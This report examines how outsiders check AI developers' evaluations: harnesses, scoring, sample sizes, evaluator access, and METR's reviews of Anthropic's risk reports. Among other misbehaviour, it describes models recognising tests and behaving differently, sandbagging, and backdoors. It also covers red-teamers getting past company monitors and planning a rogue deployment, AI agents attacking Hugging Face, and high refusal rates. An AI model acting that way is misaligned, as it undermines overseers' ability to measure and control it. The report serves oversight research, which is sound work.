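The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra also scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

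OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied, in effect, that a shared, minimal harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It now publishes both scores with labels.

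Comparisons of scores can leave out which harness produced each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The outlet admitted making the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

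A test of dangerous ability should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build or buy. A developer that used a bare harness could honestly report a score that far understates what its model can do after release.

### Budget, scoring and transcripts

The computing budget can limit a score in the same way. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The cap kept results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledged, understated what the models could do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report these limits along with the prompts, tools and any extra training.

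Scoring rules differ even among tests that look alike. Epoch AI lists some cyber benchmarks as scored by pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, and others by pass@8, pass@12 or pass@16, which count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, it scores 20% on pass@1, 83% on pass@8 and 97% on pass@16. The multi-attempt scores make sense if an attacker can retry freely, and pass@1 makes sense if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

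The format of the questions also affects scores. When OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes a harder version in which SecureBio, which had created the test, later asked them to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show o3's improvement over o1 in a potentially dangerous skill. Where an AI model does the grading, outsiders also need to know which model it was and what instructions it had, since such graders tend to favour models from their own family.

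Transcripts show why a model got its score. A zero might mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it refused, or that the harness crashed. According to Charnock and colleagues, reading the model's reasoning can help distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit in ability. Outsiders can't always read that reasoning. For example, ARC Prize ran the adapter tests on Astra but couldn't see the reasoning that the harness preserved.

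### Six successes in ten against three in ten

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, one version of the model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later did so in 6 of 10, an apparent doubling of the success rate.

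Fisher's exact test works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally capable versions:

1. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the versions were equally capable, it would be pure luck which version got which successes.
2. There are 184,756 ways to deal ten of the 20 results to the first version.
3. In 34,166 of them, or 18.5%, the first version gets three successes or fewer.
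4. It gets six or more just as often, which would be an equally large gap in the other direction.
5. Adding the two gives a *p*-value of about 0.37.

With ten runs per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 30% and 60% more than a third of the time, so these runs can't establish either that the newer version is better or that the two are equal. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison of this size would reach the usual 5% significance level only about 12% of the time.

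To detect a gap between 30% and 60% in 80% of replications, each version needs about 40 runs by the usual formula: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)². Fisher's test is stricter and would need somewhat more. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, 80 runs across the two versions could use 8 billion tokens.

AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger. The newer version also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Evaluators can learn more from each expensive run by counting the steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. For example, the first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model at the time averaged 16.

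Large differences between runs are common. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third, although the software started in an identical state each time. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of three models on a set of coding tasks. A model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and some variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. An improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise.

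### How deeply outsiders can look

Outsiders usually test a model by sending it questions and reading the replies, which is known as black-box access. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access opens all of the internals. Charnock and colleagues combine these with how much the developer tells the evaluator, to give three levels:

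| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and sample sizes | Models with significant gains in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | Major jumps in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

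Grey-box access can reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. An evaluator who can read the probability a model assigns to each possible answer doesn't have to estimate it by asking the same question a hundred times. This mostly helps with tests that have short answers, since a long cyber attack involves thousands of choices. Further training can also bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal.

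An evaluator who watches a model take over a network in a black-box test has seen what it can do. A test in which the model does nothing alarming is less informative, because black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe, which fits the second case better than the first. Inspecting a model's internals gives evaluators another way to look for backdoors.

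Evaluators need time to make use of deeper access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a model can change a good deal in its last month of development, so evaluators who start early to get more time may test a version that the developer never releases.

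### Secrets on both sides

Developers have commercial reasons to restrict access to their models. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can help a rival infer parts of its design. Developers also worry that details of safeguards would help attackers.

Evaluators also keep some of their test questions secret. They usually reach a model through the developer's servers, so the developer could record all their questions and train later models on them. Some developers promise certain customers that they keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. ARC Prize handles the risk by keeping one set of games away from commercial servers and using a "semi-private" set for models such as Astra. Another reason for secrecy is that questions about cyber attacks or weapons can themselves be dangerous. A developer that wanted to cheat wouldn't need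 software to detect a test, as Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing its model.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy and discuss three kinds of solution. The simplest is an intermediary that both sides trust, which would see everything and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be unbiased.

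A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the model secret. Existing proposals assume that the developer sees the whole test, so they protect the model but not the test. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a developer had not recorded an evaluator's questions. The calculations would also have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for the largest models.

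The third solution uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a test without exposing the model or the questions. An early demonstration worked only for benchmark questions, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. It also needed everyone to be online at once.

If an evaluator keeps a test secret, nobody else can replicate or criticise it, and the developer can't help the evaluator run it well. Anthropic said after one early evaluation that it could have made the test more effective if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. They also suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators whose tests must stay private.

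### What developers publish and whom they let test

STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers most of the seven requirements for chemical and biological benchmarks. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum and a fuller version. If publishing a detail would be hazardous, the developer shows it to an independent body such as AISI, which confirms in the developer's report that it has seen the evidence. Outsiders can then rely on someone other than the developer, but they still can't check the detail themselves. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that even a very full report may not allow replication if the model version, harness or questions are private.

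*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predated the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria that the comparison summarised, there were seven that no report met. Among other things, all three lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. On other points, some companies reported what others left out. Google gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no margins of error.

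Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can still test its public products, but doing so may break its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for such work. Their terms prohibited jailbreaks even for safety research, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. The brief proposes a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. Many software companies already make this commitment to security researchers, who also have some protection from the US Department of Justice.

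A safe harbour would let AI researchers work more like the team that tested Volkswagen's cars without asking the company. It would not give them access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. Limits on how fast ordinary users can send questions might also keep them from collecting enough runs.

### When the model recognises the test

An outsider could have all seven items on the checklist and still reproduce a misleading result. Suppose a model never attacks unauthorised targets when it recognises a test, but does so 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 95% of the developer's runs as tests, the developer will record a rate of about 1%, and an outsider who repeats the test exactly will too. More runs will make both more confident in that figure, even though the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, is 20%.

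Models can infer a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not measure whether the agent behaved differently as a result.

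A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it suspects a test, which is one of the best reasons to share full transcripts. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly have reflected its awareness of being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so evaluators can also make the setting look more like ordinary work, or use white-box access to look for signs of recognition inside the model.

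Researchers got around the problem with Volkswagen by driving the cars on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is examining the record of what it does for real users, but for most leading models the developer holds that record.

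## What outsiders found when they checked AI developers' results

Outsiders have checked AI developers' results with whatever access they could get, from a model's public version to eleven weeks with a company's internal records.

### A maths score and a chatbot leaderboard

The best-known early checks measured models' capabilities rather than their safety, but safety tests could have the same problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open. It also held back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

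When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the public version and got about 10%. This did not prove the December figure false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with much more computing power, and the two runs used different selections of problems. The rerun could neither confirm nor rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, which a reader might have suspected from the two percentages alone.

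Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high by chance. The site's operators disputed the analysis and said it was not unfair for one developer to enter more models than its rivals.

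Newer models have replaced all of these, and some publishers now label scores more carefully, as ARC Prize does when it reports results from two harnesses. But a developer could still test 27 versions of a safeguard and report only the best result.

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI published its half of the results on 27 August. Its tests covered which instructions a model follows when they conflict, how well it resists jailbreaks, how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes. In one set of factual tests, Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave few answers. Jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1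 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, was substantially better at resisting misuse.

A rival has no reason to make a competitor's model look safe, so a good result from a rival is more credible than one from the developer. A bad result is harder to interpret. OpenAI had presumably trained its own models to avoid the failures it tests for, so its tests may be harder for Claude than for OpenAI's models even if neither is safer overall. The exchange also covered only public models, which the companies' own leaders had already decided to release. A rival's test of an unreleased model could inform that decision, but few developers would want to hand one over.

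### Reviewing a method and attacking a monitor

Outsiders can sometimes improve a test without running it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. An attacker could remove its safeguards, so OpenAI tried to do so first by training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even then the model did not reach the High threshold. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on about half of their recommendations, including most of the urgent ones. On 23 October METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

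This kind of review takes few resources and directly addresses elicitation, the part of a test where a developer can most easily fall short without saying anything false. Reviewers can object to weak training or a missing tool while the developer still has time to fix the problem. But they can't tell whether the developer then ran the test properly, and the developer decides which advice to follow.

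METR has also tested two companies' systems meant to catch AI agents that misbehave inside the company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system, with a similar result.

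An attack of this kind can produce much firmer evidence than a review. If someone gets past a monitor, the developer can't reasonably claim that the monitor catches everything, and both sides can repeat the attack to confirm it. However, the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how likely a misbehaving model is to find one, or how many remain. One or two people found several in three weeks, which suggests that they hadn't found them all.

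### Reviews that accepted the conclusion but not the argument

Risk reports are harder to check than single tests because they combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement. Anthropic published its first in October 2025 as practice for future obligations under its own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

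Anthropic had an internal team and METR review its pilot sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions. An outsider who has seen both can tell readers whether the redacted passages would change the conclusion. Both the internal team and METR accepted the conclusion but had concerns about some of the arguments and the quality of the evidence.

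In March 2026, METR did a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR also had its own evidence, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several unpublished tests. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and listed the differences between the two reviews. Readers need the first review to tell which problems Anthropic fixed after METR saw the report.

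METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, was the most critical review. It said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model.

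They thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their own work. In a trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

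Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A mistake like that matters more in a small survey. Suppose nine of ten researchers say that a model can't do some part of their job, and the tenth doesn't answer. Counting the missing answer as a "no" makes the result unanimous. If the tenth researcher has seen the model do that work, the survey's most important observation is left out.

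The most serious flaw was probably that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation of research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this could also be dangerous.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and evidence that would give earlier warning of rapid progress.

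### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was writing a large majority of the company's code and that research was going significantly faster as a result. But the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not. METR became involved at the company's invitation and published two documents on 5 November.

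METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's report, using the public and private versions and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, before the danger becomes serious.

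The other document was METR's much larger assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could use. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and grading rubrics
- the history of improvements in training methods and of the computing power used for training
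- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed which advances
- the amount of code that staff produced and the computing power they spent on AI agents
- internal surveys on how much AI helped each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff

METR called this access unprecedented, though Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analyzed data and commented on METR's work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help must have improved the assessment, but they could also have influenced which explanations METR took seriously.

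### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The estimate compares how fast that number rose in two periods:

1. Each model gets an index score and a date.
2. One growth rate describes the models up to October 2025, and another describes those since.
3. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the acceleration.

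The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year, it would now be rising by about 28.5 points a year. Anthropic would then have made almost two years of progress in the past year, measured at the old pace.

An estimate of this kind depends on where the analyst puts the break between the two periods, as Anthropic's April analysis of Claude Mythos Preview had shown. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the later Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure was based on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single strong model could account for most of it. METR had a year of results after its break, so its figure is much steadier.

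The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. METR had scores for three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Zvi thought that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle that by rerunning the benchmarks, because the necessary models haven't been released.

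METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the confidence interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks that evaluators can easily grade. Most METR staff on the project accepted this judgement, though they disagreed among themselves.

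METR gave reasons why the figure might be too high or too low. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

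### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A company could progress faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it considered this number very uncertain.

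METR acknowledged that some of the supporting evidence was weak. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

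Both figures can be roughly right. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at half of their work and doesn't help with the rest, they finish the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, because the unaided half takes nearly all the remaining time. Research also needs experiments, which take computing power and can't always be sped up by having researchers work faster.

Outsiders had already used published figures to try to estimate the effect of AI on Anthropic's research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa also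 disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

Kwa's result can't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not the output of each researcher. Relying on public data also meant he had to make a strong assumption about the quality of the code, while METR's later team could compare the models directly.

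METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Two answers about one threshold

Anthropic's own figures had been rising for months.

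| Time in 2026 | Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Significant, but not believed to be double |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
| By early November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

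METR's interval includes 1.5, 1.7 and 2, so the benchmark data can't show that Anthropic was wrong in September to deny a sustained doubling. Requiring the doubling to be sustained helps prevent false alarms like the 4.28 in April, but it also leads to late recognition, which Anthropic later admitted.

Anthropic's threshold also requires a doubling relative to progress without significant help from AI. A rough calculation from METR's figures shows how much this matters:

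1. Call the old rate of progress 1, so that the new rate is 1.9 and the increase is 0.9.
2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.72.
3. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.9 − 0.72, or 1.18.
4. The actual rate is therefore about 1.6 times the rate without AI.

At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives a little over 2. On these assumptions, Anthropic had crossed the threshold only if the true acceleration was near the high end of the range. But the old rate may already have included some help from AI, which would make the true ratio higher, and Anthropic's policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. "Plausible" therefore seems a fair description of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the assessment, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

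Newer data can explain part of the disagreement. Two of the three unreleased models finished training after the period the August report covered, so Anthropic could not have included their scores. Newer data doesn't explain all of it, because METR criticized the public report for understating the acceleration at the time.

Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish responded for the company and did not dispute METR's findings. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and its position on the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold.

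### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but most of its best evidence is missing from the public version.

METR included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either there or elsewhere in the text, though it had to keep some descriptions vague to avoid revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, which they usually can't tell from a system card, but they still can't judge the missing information.

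The effect differs between METR's conclusions.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | The estimate from the index and its interval | A detailed description of the data METR used |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | The figure, METR's doubts about it, and a summary of the surveys and interviews | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
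| There is no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months | The finding and METR's low confidence in it | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |

The first conclusion is the easiest to check and the least important for forecasting. Whether the acceleration will continue depends on its cause and on the bottlenecks, and readers mostly have to trust METR about both. METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so a second analyst might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

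McCandlish said the redacted information was commercially sensitive. He also worried that it would guide rivals' work, which he thought would increase the danger METR had described. He called the redactions a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The worry about a roadmap is serious. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating dangerously, a detailed public explanation of how to accelerate it could do real harm. But, as with omitted test questions, a developer with something to hide could give the same reason for withholding details. The argument also applies only to publication, so a second evaluator or a government body could still read the full report in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Zvi suggested that Congress should ask to see the report, by subpoena if necessary.

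Anthropic's redactions don't suggest that it was trying to make itself look good. A few weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public, it let METR publish conclusions that contradicted Anthropic's own August report. A company that cared only about appearances would have had more reason to prevent the assessment altogether.

### How often a check overturned a conclusion

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. Each time, it found fault with the evidence or how Anthropic had presented it, and in May it found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic did give up its conclusion about the threshold for accelerated research, after METR had cast doubt on it without rejecting it. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed, but Anthropic was also preparing a legal filing and had newer data, so it might have changed its position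 anyway.

Three agreements are weak evidence that developers' conclusions are generally sound. Even if METR would have caught every false conclusion, three agreements are compatible with an error rate of up to about 63%. Anthropic also invited the reviews and supplied much of the evidence. The conclusions were not especially difficult to defend, since in early 2026 most people would have accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate a whole field of research.

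The risk will probably be harder to judge for later models. In May, METR could reject Anthropic's survey and still reach a conclusion, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and could see how the public was using it. In November, the most informative evidence was about unreleased models and internal research methods, and METR could get it only from Anthropic.

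## The terms on which evaluators work inside AI companies

Evidence about an unreleased model exists only inside the company that built it, so an evaluator can see and publish only what its agreement with that company allows. These agreements were once informal. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had tried out pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access, but no formal arrangement committed them to continue.

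### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Evaluators could use their work in non-commercial research, but OpenAI had to approve every publication in writing beforehand. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those grounds, so under the published terms it could also have refused approval because it disliked a conclusion.

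The contracts defined confidential information to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produced, whatever an evaluator discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator therefore couldn't disclose those terms without OpenAI's permission unless OpenAI had already made them public.

A model counted as unreleased if that particular version was not public when the evaluator wanted to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a test version deceives its users, and OpenAI releases a safer, retrained version in April. The March version never becomes public, so the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it. OpenAI is more likely to fix serious problems than minor ones before release, so this rule tends to keep the worst findings secret. Under the terms in one of the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except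 for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

OpenAI had good reasons to review evaluators' reports before publication. It gave some evaluators models with fewer safeguards and let others read the models' raw reasoning, and either could help an attacker or a rival. METR, Apollo Research and a third tester, Irregular, all published reports after OpenAI's review. But readers can't tell from the approved reports whether OpenAI refused any others, or whether evaluators softened their drafts to get approval.

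### Visits of a few days or weeks

In 2026, companies began to let evaluators work on their premises. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, drew partly on such an exercise. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an "evil Claude". His task was to work out how to start a rogue deployment (a model running outside the company's control) without getting caught. A tester in this role has to learn what a model working inside the company could learn, such as who reads the logs and which actions nobody reviews, and can't find this out by sending questions to the public version.

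OpenAI gave much less time to the outsiders who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. The inquiry is better evidence for what it found than for the absence of anything else, because the investigators could check messages that the agents had flagged but couldn't reread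 everything the agents had passed over.

OpenAI also granted the time in stages. The investigators presumably had to choose what to examine first without knowing whether OpenAI would let them return, and that uncertainty gave them a reason not to offend the company.

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August and reported in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and required them to use its devices, which never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact.

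The researchers couldn't independently disclose any redactions OpenAI made to the summary, so readers can't tell whether anything was removed. METR had better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic, because it could at least tell readers where information was missing. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

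### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies had usually brought in outside reviewers after most of the training, shortly before a model's release. Reviewers who arrive then can miss misbehaviour that appeared during training, and they learn little about how the company uses the model internally. They also can't tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on their test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, argued that outsiders need the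 training data and evaluation logs to determine this, and gave the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down.

On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks every leading AI company to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

1. Evaluators should have full control over their reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
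2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact material only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after reporting such findings.
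5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions should be sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

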